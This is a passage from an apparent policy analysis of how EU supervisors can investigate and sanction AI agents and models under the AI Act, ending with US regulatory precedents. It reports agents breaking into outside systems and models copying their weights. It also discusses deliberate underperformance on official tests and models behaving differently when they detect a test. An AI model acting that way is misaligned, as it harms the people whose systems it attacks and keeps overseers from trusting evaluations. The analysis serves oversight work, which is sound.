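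The real ratio for agents could be far higher, because one company can run thousands of them at once. If every attempt to falsify a record required its own report, one week of testing on the scale of the Hugging Face attack could produce hundreds of reports. A national authority would have seven days to take appropriate measures on each, and the AI Office, whose enforcement team began work with 36 people, would have to identify the important ones. A company might also deliberately hide a serious incident among the minor ones.

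But the hospital figures also show a weakness in a threshold based on harm. If more than 99 in 100 safety events cause no serious injury, a supervisor that hears only about serious injuries misses nearly all the evidence of what goes wrong. Whether a failure ends in injury often depends on chance, such as whether a nurse notices the wrong dose. So a harm threshold reduces the number of reports without reliably selecting the most dangerous failures.

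The volume of reports is also easier to manage than the Commission's argument implies. The Code already lets a company combine similar serious incidents in one report, and the same could work for near misses. A filter also doesn't have to depend on harm. The trigger for a model that copies its own weights depends on what the model did, and it is unlikely to produce many reports. A similar trigger for agents that get past a security barrier on an outside system would have covered the wiki incident, while leaving out the misclassifications and brief outages that make up most of the unimportant reports.

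## How supervisors investigate, and what they can order

An incident report contains the company's own explanation of what went wrong. The supervisor has to check that explanation and decide what the company must change. National authorities and the Commission follow different procedures for this, and the Commission can examine the model itself in much more depth.

### A national investigation

In this scenario, the hospital agent from the earlier example triages emergency patients, the high-risk rules already apply, and a national authority supervises the agent. The authority has heard that the agent reordered the waiting list, and it suspects a danger to patients.

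Article 74 of the EU AI Act (text on artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives the authority full access to the provider's documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system. The authority can see the source code only if it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and only after tests and audits of the provider's material have failed to settle the question.

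The code may not explain why the agent reordered the patient list. In an ordinary scheduling program, an engineer could find the line that put one patient ahead of another. An agent's code shows which records it can open and when it has to ask a nurse, but the choice to reorder the list came from the model's weights, which Article 74 does not mention. If the provider rents the model, it does not have the weights. The authority can then ask the AI Office for help under Article 75, and the Office has 30 days to supply whatever information about the model the Office considers relevant.

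For agents outside the high-risk category, the authority must rely on the EU's general market surveillance regulation. It lets inspectors demand technical documents, buy samples under a cover identity and take them apart. Article 74 allows them to do some of this remotely. An inspector could buy an ordinary subscription to a coding agent and give it work without the provider noticing.

The authority then evaluates whether the system meets the requirements that apply to it. If the system does not, the case proceeds as follows under the European Commission's *Article 79*:

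1. The authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most.
2. The company has to correct every affected system that it has made available in the EU, including those in other countries.
3. If the company does not do enough, the authority restricts or bans the system on its national market and notifies the Commission and the other states.
4. If nobody objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and the other authorities must make sure that suitable restrictions apply in their markets too. For a breach of the Act's prohibitions, the period is 30 days.

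The 15 days start only when the authority has found a breach. Article 79 sets no deadline for the evaluation that comes first, and a triage agent can rank many patients during that time.

In its notification, the authority must also state the kind of breach it found. The text on ai-act-law.eu gives four options: a prohibited practice, a failure to meet the high-risk requirements, a flaw in the technical standards, and a breach of the transparency rules. The hospital agent fits the high-risk option if, for example, nurses had no effective way to override it, but a coding agent that broke into a server fits none of the four.

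### Alerts from the Scientific Panel

For general-purpose models, a case can start with a warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office and national authorities. The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the Panel to send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Panel does not need an incident or a victim, so it could send an alert about an agent that deceives its testers but has not yet harmed anyone.

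A majority of the members must support the alert, which means 31 experts if the Panel is full. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or order measures. It may also close the alert without acting. A national authority that asks the Office to investigate an AI system may wait four months for the same kind of answer.

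The experts' main difficulty is getting evidence, because they cannot question a company themselves. A member in charge of a task can ask the AI Office to obtain documents, but only with the support of a third of the Panel, or 20 members. The Office can refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate. Otherwise the experts depend on published reports or hearings with outside parties.

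The Panel's special meeting on 9 October 2026 dealt with incidents in which developers had lost control of models. According to the European Commission, the experts also discussed monitorability (how well people can follow what a model is doing) and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. The Panel's members include Hjalmar Wijk, who had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission mentions no outcome or alert in its account of the meeting. It can investigate without an alert, but an alert would have required the AI Office to decide within two weeks.

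### How the Commission examines a model

The European Commission prefers to start with informal talks and uses its formal powers only when these are not enough. Its page of answers for providers, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, describes technical compliance dialogues as "a first tool of choice". The AI Office had held such dialogues since 2025, but if Benifei's complaint is right, the Commission learned of the Hugging Face attack from a corporate blog.

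The mildest formal step is a request for documents or information. Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled its first requests, in August, "Simple request for information". Under the Omnibus, a company that receives a "simple request" about an AI system may decline to answer. For models, however, the European Commission's *Article 91* requires the provider to supply what the Commission asks for, and incomplete or misleading answers can lead to a fine. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises providers to arrange legal review and accuracy checks before a request arrives, so the Commission will often receive carefully prepared answers.

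The AI Office can evaluate a company's AI model directly. *Article 92* of the EU AI Act permits this when the company's information is insufficient to judge whether it complies, or when the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. Either way, the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the access that the European Commission can demand, including to a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. It can inspect and change the system's state while the model is running, and ask for everything the provider's own employees can use. At OpenAI, this should include versions with some safeguards switched off, like those that attacked Hugging Face. The Commission can also make the provider disable any logging that would record what the evaluators do. A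 provider that saw the test questions in its logs might train its next version to answer them correctly.

If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can request that the provider reduce that risk. The European Commission's *Article 93* also covers requests to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that ignores these requests can be fined.

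Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. The company also has a right to see the file, but only its outside lawyers and experts may see the most sensitive documents. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose the fine, according to the text on the Future of Life Institute's website.

In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures after only a preliminary finding of a breach. The Commission could, for example, block a model's release. A company might challenge such an order in court. Articles 90 to 93 of the Act do not mention interim measures. The Act authorised the Commission to write detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards, and a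 court may decide that this did not allow it to create a new power.

The Omnibus gives the AI Office a separate set of powers for supervising AI systems rather than models. The table compares the powers that matter most in an investigation.

| Power | National authority, for systems | AI Office, for systems | Commission, for models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| See source code | High-risk systems, under the two conditions in Article 74 | The same | Yes, in an evaluation |
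| Examine weights | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, but it can order access to the system | Yes, in an evaluation |
| Enter business premises | Yes | Yes, within the EU | Not mentioned |
| Impose daily penalties on a company that resists | Depends on national law | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | No separate power |

When a company builds an agent on its own model, the AI Office can combine the powers in the last two columns. For example, it could inspect OpenAI's premises in Ireland for records about an agent and evaluate the underlying model remotely. If a start-up built the agent on another company's model, the same investigation would need two supervisors.

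### Tests that the model recognises

Inspectors who test a product assume that it behaves the same way in the test as in use. This is true of a lift, which carries test weights as it carries passengers. But software can detect a test and behave differently, as Volkswagen's engine software did in emissions tests. Volkswagen's engineers had to program it to do this, whereas an AI model may learn to do so in training even if nobody intended it to.

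Gardhouse and colleagues cite research that suggests some agents behave differently when they expect monitoring. But suspecting a test does not always make a model behave better. To find out whether it would have acted the same way in real work, testers would have to compare its behaviour with and without signs of a test, or compare the test with logs from ordinary use. They would also need to know how often the model suspects a test when there is none. In one of the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude Mythos 5 concluded that it was in a simulation while attacking real systems. A model that suspects tests everywhere could be dangerous because it may believe that its actions have no consequences.

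A model could also score below its ability in a test, which the Code of Practice counts as deception if the model does it deliberately. Suppose a model can solve 40 of 100 hacking tasks but solves only 15 when it detects signs of an official test. The Commission might then accept weaker safeguards than it should. The score would not look suspicious, because a less capable model could also solve 15. An open refusal would be much easier for a supervisor to deal with, because it would be visible in the results.

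Official tests are still valuable. An agent that prioritises a sprained ankle over a suspected heart attack has failed, and the authority can act on that result. The company might object that the model behaved badly only because it inferred that the patients were imaginary, but the company would have to explain why the model's behaviour depends on that inference. Good results are harder to interpret, especially in tests of whether an agent will deceive people or escape supervision.

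Supervisors could make their tests more reliable by giving a model the same task under several descriptions and checking whether its results change. National inspectors could also use an agent through an ordinary customer account, where there are fewer signs of a test, and compare the results with the provider's. The Commission's power to disable logging helps keep the company from learning about a test, but it doesn't make the test harder for the model to detect. The Commission's access to the model's internal state may be more useful, because evaluators could try to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and see whether its behavior changes. It is unknown how well this would work in an official evaluation.

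### What withdrawal achieves

A supervisor that has enough evidence and wants a model off the market can order a withdrawal or a recall. Under the Act, withdrawing an AI system means preventing it from reaching further customers. Recalling it means getting it back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service, or disabling it. The effect of either order depends on where the model runs.

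The provider can carry out the order quickly when the model runs on servers abroad and customers reach it over the internet. OpenAI did not have to collect anything from its Italian users when it blocked them in 2023. In this respect, a recall works better for a chatbot than for a charger, which its owner may forget about for years.

But the order protects customers in the EU much better than it protects computers there. An agent that works for an American customer on American servers can break into a company's network in Lyon, whether or not anyone in France can buy the agent. The attack on Hugging Face did not involve a customer at all. If the provider refuses to cooperate, the AI Office cannot send inspectors to the American data centre, because the Omnibus limits its inspections to premises in the EU. As a last resort against a serious risk, the general market surveillance regulation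 lets authorities order that access to a website be restricted, but this would also affect only users in Europe.

Article 93 refers to restricting a model's availability on the market, withdrawing it and recalling it, but not to switching it off. A model that a company uses only internally is not on sale, so it cannot be withdrawn. A company could also take a model off sale and continue to use it on its own code and servers, where it may have more permissions than any customer would give it. The Commission could try to order a shutdown to reduce systemic risk, but it would first have to establish that the Act covers the model, which is unresolved in the pending cases.

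Withdrawal is least effective for models with downloadable weights. The provider can delete the files from its website, but it usually does not know who has copies and cannot disable them. Anyone with a copy can modify it and pass it on. National authorities can still act against companies that build the model into their products, one company at a time, but they can do little about a hobbyist or a criminal with a copy.

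For such a model, the best time to intervene is before release. The Commission may already know about the model, because providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. It could then use an interim measure to stop the release, but it would need a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the law. Before the release, the provider can argue that most of its duties have not begun, so the Commission's legal case is weakest then and improves only after the weights are public.

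### Orders to change safeguards

Changing how a hosted model works often makes more sense than removing it. The provider can narrow an agent's permissions or add a check before it contacts outside systems, and the change can apply to every customer at once. It may also protect people outside the EU, since a company has little reason to maintain a less secure version for them. For an internal model, the appropriate remedy is better containment, provided that the Act applies. If a model's weights are downloadable, anyone who runs a copy can remove the safeguards.

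The wording of Article 93 makes such orders harder than they should be. The Commission can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and the provider's representative in the EU. This power does not extend to Article 55, which contains the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk. To demand a safer sandbox, the Commission would probably have to evaluate the model first and show serious concern about a systemic risk. Article 93 does not expressly attach these conditions to a withdrawal. A court would probably not accept that the Commission can ban a model more easily than it can order a sandbox repaired, but a provider could use the gap to delay an order.

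A negotiated solution avoids some of these problems. If a provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and end the case. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation by promising to change their conduct. Christoph warns that accepting vague, non-binding assurances would teach providers that the AI Office wants to avoid confrontation. The Commission can reopen a case if the provider breaks its commitments or supplied misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

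Someone also has to check that the new safeguards work. If the remedy is further training to make the model more honest, the supervisor needs a behavioural test to confirm that the training worked, and the model may detect the test. Inspectors can check other safeguards without relying on the model's behaviour. They can try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox, read the list of accounts that an agent may use, or confirm that the activity log is on a machine that the agent cannot change. These checks are closer to what product inspectors already do, and they would have been relevant to the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic that led to the break-ins.

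### Fines

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. He notes that the GDPR allows fines of up to 4% and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, up to 6%.

A fine applies to the company, so a company that breaks a duty under the Act can be fined whether its model runs abroad, stays in the laboratory or is already on thousands of other computers. The Commission can fine a breach of Article 55 without first requesting measures. The maximum fine is the same for refusing access to a model as for neglecting a systemic risk, so a provider cannot lower its maximum fine by hiding the evidence.

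Fines are slow, however, and they do not stop an agent that is still running. The closest precedent Christoph cites is the Digital Services Act. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers under the Act, and then against several other platforms, but none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph argues that the proceedings still changed the platforms' behaviour, because the companies saw that the Commission was willing to investigate.

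The Commission must also show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, so it has to examine what people at the company knew and what they did about it. The agent's intentions are irrelevant, so the Commission does not have to argue about whether a model can intend anything. In OpenAI's case, the internal team's discovery in late May and the alert on 27 June would be obvious evidence. If a company had never monitored its agents, it would have no such record, and the Commission would have to argue that the failure to monitor was itself negligent.

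## Staff, expertise and access to models

To show that a company was negligent in monitoring its agents, the Commission needs people who know what good monitoring looks like. It also needs people who can test a model and notice when it is misleading them. Such people are scarce, and AI companies want to hire them too.

### How many people the AI Office has

At the end of July 2026, days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, a Commission official said it had 145 people in six teams. The regulation and compliance team had 34 and the AI safety team 38, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). These two teams, about half the office, do most of the work of supervising models. The other four have tasks such as supporting research and promoting the use of AI.

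Other published figures look inconsistent with these mainly because they count different things. In June, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its safety unit, Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

| When (2026) | Whole office | People who evaluate advanced models | Source |
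| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June | Over 140 | Over 40 | Virkkunen, in Pisonero Hernández |
| Late July | 145 | 38 | A Commission official, in Soares |
| Late July | Not given | 36 | The Next Web |
| September | Not given | About 40 | The New York Times, in Uuk |

The last three figures in the third column, and probably the first, are for the same unit. Staff turnover or different ways of counting contract staff could explain the small differences. The much-quoted figure of 36 is therefore accurate enough as a count of the evaluators, but it leaves out the compliance team, which also works on enforcement.

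Virkkunen said most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. A security engineer can check whether an agent can escape its sandbox. Finding out whether a model hides its abilities from testers takes a different skill, closer to designing a psychology experiment, and her answer doesn't show how many staff have it.

Complaints about the AI Office's size began before the summer's break-ins. In April, Politico reported that officials inside the office considered it understaffed and too low in the EU hierarchy to respond to a major crisis, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. On 18 May, five members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission that the office's resources were not growing in line with its future tasks. The Next Web lists the signatories as Benifei, Sergey Lagodinsky, Kim van Sparrentak, Axel Voss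 and Kristian Vigenin. They come from several political groups, and Voss is an ally of the Commission's president, so the letter would be hard to dismiss as opposition politics.

In February the Commission gave lower priority to several of the Act's implementing rules, including the criteria for designating a model as posing systemic risk, according to an internal document described in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Those criteria matter for agents because a model's autonomy can be a reason to designate it. The Commission may have had reasons other than staffing for the delay, but with spare staff it would have had less need to choose which rules to work on first.

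The most specific estimate of the office's staffing needs comes from Pour Demain, a non-profit think tank. Christoph reports that it recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, more than double the 72 now in the compliance and safety teams. The office has 145 people in total, but most of the other 73 do not supervise models. Christoph does not give the calculation behind the recommended figure, so it is better treated as a rough indication of scale.

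### The 38 extra posts

The Commission asked for 38 more people in its Omnibus proposal of November 2025, which is available through the parliamentary database IPEX. The safety team also had 38 people in July, but this is a coincidence. The financial statement attached to the proposal estimates that the office's new tasks need 53 full-time staff. The office would move 15 existing employees to these tasks and recruit the other 38 from outside the permanent civil service, as contract staff or experts on loan from national governments.

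These posts are for supervising AI systems, such as chatbots and agents that run on their provider's own model. The tasks include handling complaints and serious incidents, checking documents and source code, imposing penalties, and assessing some high-risk systems before sale. The statement mentions the "unique challenges posed by agentic AI" but does not specify how many posts would address them. The request would therefore do little to help the team that evaluates models, except where one investigation covers both an agent and its model. Moving 15 people could weaken existing work, since the statement describes current staff as fully occupied.

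Pay may be a further obstacle. The statement budgets about €4.9 million in 2027 for 48 contract and seconded staff, including the 38 recruits and ten people already at the office. That is roughly €101,000 each, including the employer's costs. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much.

The final law goes further than the proposal in requiring the Commission to give the AI Office adequate staff, money and technical resources, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). But it doesn't specify how much is adequate, and the money has to come from the EU's annual budget.

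The Commission planned to pay for the new staff from Digital Europe, the EU's funding programme for digital technology. In September, the Council of the EU's *Draft general budget of the European Union for the financial year 2027* (2026) proposed cutting €55 million from that programme. Where the Council cut support spending, it targeted costs other than salaries, so the posts were not necessarily at risk. Parliament's budget committee voted to reverse all the Council's cuts, according to *The European Union’s budget for 2027* (2026), a page by the Parliament's research service, EPRS.

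The Brussels Times' *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus* (2026) reports that the two institutions reached a deal on 11 November and that Parliament approved the budget later that month by 406 votes to 184. EPRS's *Budgetary procedure 2027* (2026) highlights increases for programmes such as research, humanitarian aid and border management, but not for the AI Office. This leaves open whether the posts were granted, because the Commission intended to fund them by moving money within Digital Europe and did not need an increase. Even if they were granted, new staff would probably arrive after the Commission had decided whether to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic.

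### What Article 70 requires of national authorities

For national authorities, the AI Act sets requirements for expertise as well as numbers. Article 70(3) obliges each state to give them adequate technical, financial and human resources. They must have enough staff "permanently available" whose expertise covers the following subjects:

- AI technologies, data and data computing, of which they need an in-depth understanding;
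- personal data protection;
- cybersecurity;
- fundamental rights;
- health and safety risks;
- existing standards and legal requirements.

The list doesn't mention testing autonomous systems or detecting deception. A government could argue that an in-depth understanding of AI technologies includes both, and a strict reader might agree, because understanding agents in depth requires knowing how they mislead testers. But an authority could satisfy the wording with a data scientist who has only checked recruitment software for bias. Cybersecurity is the most useful item for the break-ins because it covers access rights, logs and containment.

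The article also sets no minimum number of staff and leaves states largely to judge for themselves what their authorities need. Each state reviews those needs every year and reports to the Commission every two years on whether its authorities' resources are adequate. A government that has never considered the risk of losing control of AI agents is unlikely to report that it lacks people to test them.

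EU officials recognise agents as a separate technical field. The Omnibus proposal published on IPEX lists codes that independent bodies would use to show which kinds of high-risk AI they are applying to assess before sale. Agentic AI has its own code, separate from other systems that learn from their environment. The proposal makes no similar distinction for the public authorities that would check the same agents after sale. Its only change to Article 70 concerns advice to companies.

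Most states were still deciding in June 2026 who would do the work, according to the Future of Life Institute's count of designations. Each state must also name a single contact point for market surveillance, and only eight had notified theirs by March, seven months after the deadline. Gao (高, 2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, takes this figure from a European Parliament briefing.

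Setting up national supervision has been slow even in countries with large or experienced regulators, such as Germany and Ireland. Early in 2026, six months after the deadline for settling national supervisory structures had passed, Germany suggested extending it, or pausing before the Commission took late states to court. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, asked the other governments to consider the idea, according to comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

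Naming an authority is also much easier than staffing one. The counts show which bodies have the legal task, but not how many engineers they employ, and Ireland's fifteen bodies could each need someone who understands agents. In its financial statement, the Commission used states' difficulty in finding specialists as an argument for centralisation, and said it expected the AI Office to relieve states of the most complex systems. That helps with OpenAI's own agents, but national authorities still have to examine a start-up's agent built on another company's model, or an agent in a medical device.

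### Technical staff without powers

The United Kingdom instead chose a research body inside a ministry, the AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, over twice as many people as the AI Office's safety unit had in 2026. They design tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and they study loss of control directly. Australia has since set up a smaller institute with a similar advisory role.

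The British institute has no enforcement powers. Companies give it access voluntarily, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2024, when it tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. If its researchers find that a model deceives its testers, they can tell the company and the government and publish their findings, but they cannot order the company to delay the release or hand over the model's weights.

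This helps the research because a company may show more to an institute that cannot fine it, and the institute can study a behaviour without first deciding which legal provision it breaches. But the company can also end the arrangement when the results become inconvenient. The AI Office, by contrast, has strong legal powers but few people who can use the access those powers provide.

The EU and the UK could help each other. Both belong to an international network of bodies that evaluate advanced AI. Christoph explains that the network is developing shared methods and documentation standards. The AI Office could use a British test design without hiring the people who wrote it, but it would still have to run the test itself and defend the result if a provider challenged it in court.

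### The dispute over Mythos

In the spring of 2026 the Commission found that it could do little without a legal right of access. Anthropic had given its new model, Claude Mythos, only to selected organisations because it could find and exploit weaknesses in software. European officials wanted to know what the model could do to European networks.

On 6 May the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told a parliamentary committee that her staff had talked with Anthropic but had not obtained access to the model. LaCasse reports that she still called its capabilities significant, based on her office's analysis. Without access, that analysis must have relied on what Anthropic and others had disclosed. Anthropic had also declined a meeting with members of the Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

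George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led OpenAI's talks with the Commission, wrote to offer access to the company's new model, which had abilities similar to those of Mythos. The offer was useful for defending European infrastructure, but it could not help answer questions about Mythos itself. It also meant the companies were deciding which models their future supervisor would see.

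By June, Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos, according to Pisonero Hernández. ENISA supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office, so some of what it learned could reach the supervisors. But ENISA's job is to help protect networks. It might ask which weaknesses Mythos can find in a hospital's software, whereas the AI Office also has to ask whether Anthropic assessed the risk of losing control of the model. In late July, The Next Web reported that the office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some advanced models, including Mythos. The Commission had promised a blueprint for structured access.

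Since 2 August the Commission has been able to demand access to models instead of waiting for an invitation. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said in May that from that date it would ensure it got access to Mythos "if needed". Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may know things that a test would miss.

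The supervisors seem to have used the new power sparingly. Their known steps in the following months were requests for information, including questions in November about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others sent an open letter to the European Council that month, urging EU leaders to ensure that evaluations and, if necessary, fines would follow these requests. Their call for evaluations suggests that the office was not known to be carrying them out.

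The models that supervisors most want to see may be the most restricted ones. The right of access may not cover a model that a company offers only to chosen customers outside the EU, because such a model may not be on the European market.

### Whether a small office can be enough

Chloé Touzet, policy lead at the non-profit SaferAI, told Soares that only about 35 people at the AI Office worked on enforcement, so they should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. She said they should not wait for a major incident and could start with cyber risks, as long as they did not neglect biological risks and loss of control merely because there had been no visible warning.

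The AI Act makes companies test their own models, so the AI Office can look for weak points in their evidence and examine those closely instead of repeating every test. It can also appoint outside experts for an evaluation, including members of the Scientific Panel. The three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack showed how much a few skilled people can find out in six days with good access.

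But those investigators studied one week of one incident, with the company's cooperation. The AI Office has to supervise several companies at once, and some of them will resist. If its 38 safety staff divided their time evenly among five providers and the four risks in the Commission's notice, fewer than two people would work on each risk at each provider. In practice they would move between cases, so a crisis at one company would take people away from the others.

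The AI Office can rely on outside experts only to a limited extent. Christoph describes the pool of evaluators qualified to assess the most advanced models as even smaller than the office's own staff. Many of these evaluators may have worked for a company under investigation, or hope to. The office also needs enough expertise of its own to choose the right question, notice a weak answer and explain the result to a judge. It is smaller than the Commission's Digital Services Act team was and, unlike that team, cannot draw on years of competition cases.

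The open letter's main concern is routine checking. It notes that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and calls for the EU to be able to verify claims about things such as computing power and test results. A small team can do this for a few models if it chooses its checks well, and for those models Touzet's approach is probably the best use of the people available. The approach is much less suited to finding problems where nobody expects them. The German wiki would not have been on anyone's list of priorities, nor would an older model with too many permissions, run by a company outside the top few.

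National authorities cannot concentrate in the same way, because they have to deal with whichever agents companies in their country build or use, and there may be hundreds of small providers. They can ask the Scientific Panel's experts for help, possibly for a fee, but someone at the authority first has to realise that the problem needs an expert.

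## How other agencies handled hazards their laws did not foresee

Supervisors in other fields have also faced dangers that the drafters of their laws did not foresee. In the United States, agencies tried to apply old definitions to tobacco and greenhouse gases, and the disputes were mostly about what those definitions meant. European car inspectors had a law that covered the breach, but their test could not detect it. Bank supervisors focused so closely on individual banks that they missed a danger to all of them.

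### Tobacco

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) works under a 1938 law that defines a drug to include any article, other than food, "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". The law's definition of a medical device contains almost the same phrase. Nicotine clearly affects the body, but the word "intended" posed a difficulty because cigarette makers sold their products for pleasure and did not promise to cure anything.

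For most of the twentieth century, the FDA agreed with manufacturers that cigarettes were outside its authority. The Supreme Court's opinion in the later case, reproduced in LSU Law's *Reading a case closely*, traces this position to the FDA's predecessor in 1914. In 1977 the campaign group Action on Smoking and Health asked the agency to regulate cigarettes, arguing that people smoke to get the effects of nicotine. The FDA replied that a cigarette is not a drug unless the seller makes health claims for it. A federal appeals court sided with the agency in 1980 and added that any expansion of the law was up to Congress.

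In 1995 the FDA reversed its position and proposed tobacco rules, which it made final in August 1996. It argued that manufacturers intended the effects of nicotine because any manufacturer could foresee them, consumers used tobacco almost entirely to obtain them, and the companies' own research showed that they had designed cigarettes to deliver active doses. The FDA classified cigarettes as devices for delivering a drug and used its powers over devices because they were more flexible than its powers over drugs. The rules banned sales to anyone under 18, required shops to check the ID of buyers under 27, and restricted vending machines and advertising. The agency concentrated on children because 82% of adult smokers had smoked their first cigarette before turning 18.

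Tobacco companies sued, and a district court in North Carolina upheld the FDA's authority but rejected the limits on advertising. An appeals court then ruled against the agency altogether. The Supreme Court agreed with the appeals court in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson*, by five votes to four, on 21 March 2000 (vote and date from Ballotpedia's *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown and Williamson Tobacco Corporation*).

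The majority assumed for the sake of argument that the effects of nicotine could be "intended", but found that the rest of the law still did not fit tobacco products. Under that law, the FDA may leave a device on the market only if there is reasonable assurance that it is safe, and the agency had itself documented more than 400,000 tobacco deaths a year. According to the O'Connor Institute's excerpt of the opinion, the FDA would have had to place cigarettes in the strictest class of devices and then refuse to approve them. Yet Congress had passed six laws on tobacco and health since 1965, all on the assumption that cigarettes would stay on sale. The FDA replied that a ban would be more dangerous than the product, since millions of addicts would go into withdrawal and a black market would probably develop. The Court thought this might be sensible policy but could not reconcile it with the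 law's idea of safety.

The FDA's past statements also counted against it. The Court accepted that an agency may change its interpretation of a law, but here Congress had written its tobacco laws on the understanding that the FDA had no authority. Finally, the majority doubted that Congress would have given the agency a decision of such economic and political importance without saying so clearly. Justice Breyer was probably right when he argued in dissent that tobacco falls within the literal words of the definition, but that was not enough to give the FDA authority.

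Congress took nine more years to give the FDA authority over tobacco. Bills to do so passed the Senate in 2004 and the House in 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation*, before one became law in June 2009. The law replaced the test of safety and effectiveness, which had defeated the FDA in court, with a public health standard. The agency could now limit tar and other harmful components while adults went on buying cigarettes. In the findings of the *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act* (2009), Congress acknowledged that governments had lacked both the authority and the resources to deal with tobacco. It also said that the FDA should do the work, rather than the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, because only the FDA had the scientific expertise.

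The new law also lets the FDA bring further tobacco products under it, and in May 2016 the agency added e-cigarettes, according to Counter Tobacco. However, Congress specified in a clause that the law sets no precedent for any other industry.

Almost 14 years passed between the FDA's first proposal and the act. By the agency's estimate of 400,000 deaths a year, tobacco killed more than five million Americans in that time. Most of them had started smoking long before, so the 1996 rules would not have saved them.

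### Greenhouse gases

The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate emissions from new vehicles if it judges that they contribute to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". The Act defines air pollutants to include any physical or chemical substance that enters the outside air. Congress was mainly concerned with smog and soot when it wrote these provisions. Carbon dioxide is harmless to breathe at normal concentrations but does damage by warming the planet.

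In 1999, 19 organisations petitioned the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) recounts that they could cite a 1998 memorandum in which the agency's top lawyer concluded that it had the power to regulate carbon dioxide. Under a new administration, a new top lawyer concluded the opposite, and the EPA refused the petition in 2003. Massachusetts and 11 other states took the case to the Supreme Court, which ruled for them in 2007 by five votes to four.

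The EPA had relied on the tobacco judgment, but the majority in *Massachusetts v. EPA* saw two differences. Regulating the gases would not force the EPA to ban a product that Congress wanted to keep, and the EPA had not denied its authority for long enough for Congress to have built other laws on that position. Congress had also deliberately defined air pollutants broadly. The Court required the EPA to decide on scientific grounds whether the gases were dangerous, but did not order it to regulate them.

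In its December 2009 endangerment finding, the EPA concluded that six greenhouse gases threaten health and welfare through effects such as heatwaves, worse air quality and rising seas. It also found that American vehicles contribute to the problem, producing about 4% of global emissions. The first standards for cars followed in 2010, more than ten years after the petition. Courts rejected challenges to the finding in 2012 and 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear either appeal, according to Mondaq's *The Future of Climate Change Regulation and Litigation*.

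The EPA's authority over a hazard did not allow it to order every measure that would reduce it. For existing power plants, the Clean Air Act lets the agency set limits that reflect the "best system of emission reduction". In its Clean Power Plan of 2015, the EPA took this to include moving electricity production from coal to gas, wind and solar power. The Supreme Court suspended the plan in 2016, before it took effect, and ruled in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that the agency had exceeded its authority. The Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for a decision of such economic and political weight. Lawyers call this the major questions doctrine, and the tobacco judgment was one of its main sources. The EPA could still limit a coal plant's emissions, but it could not base those limits on moving production to other energy sources.

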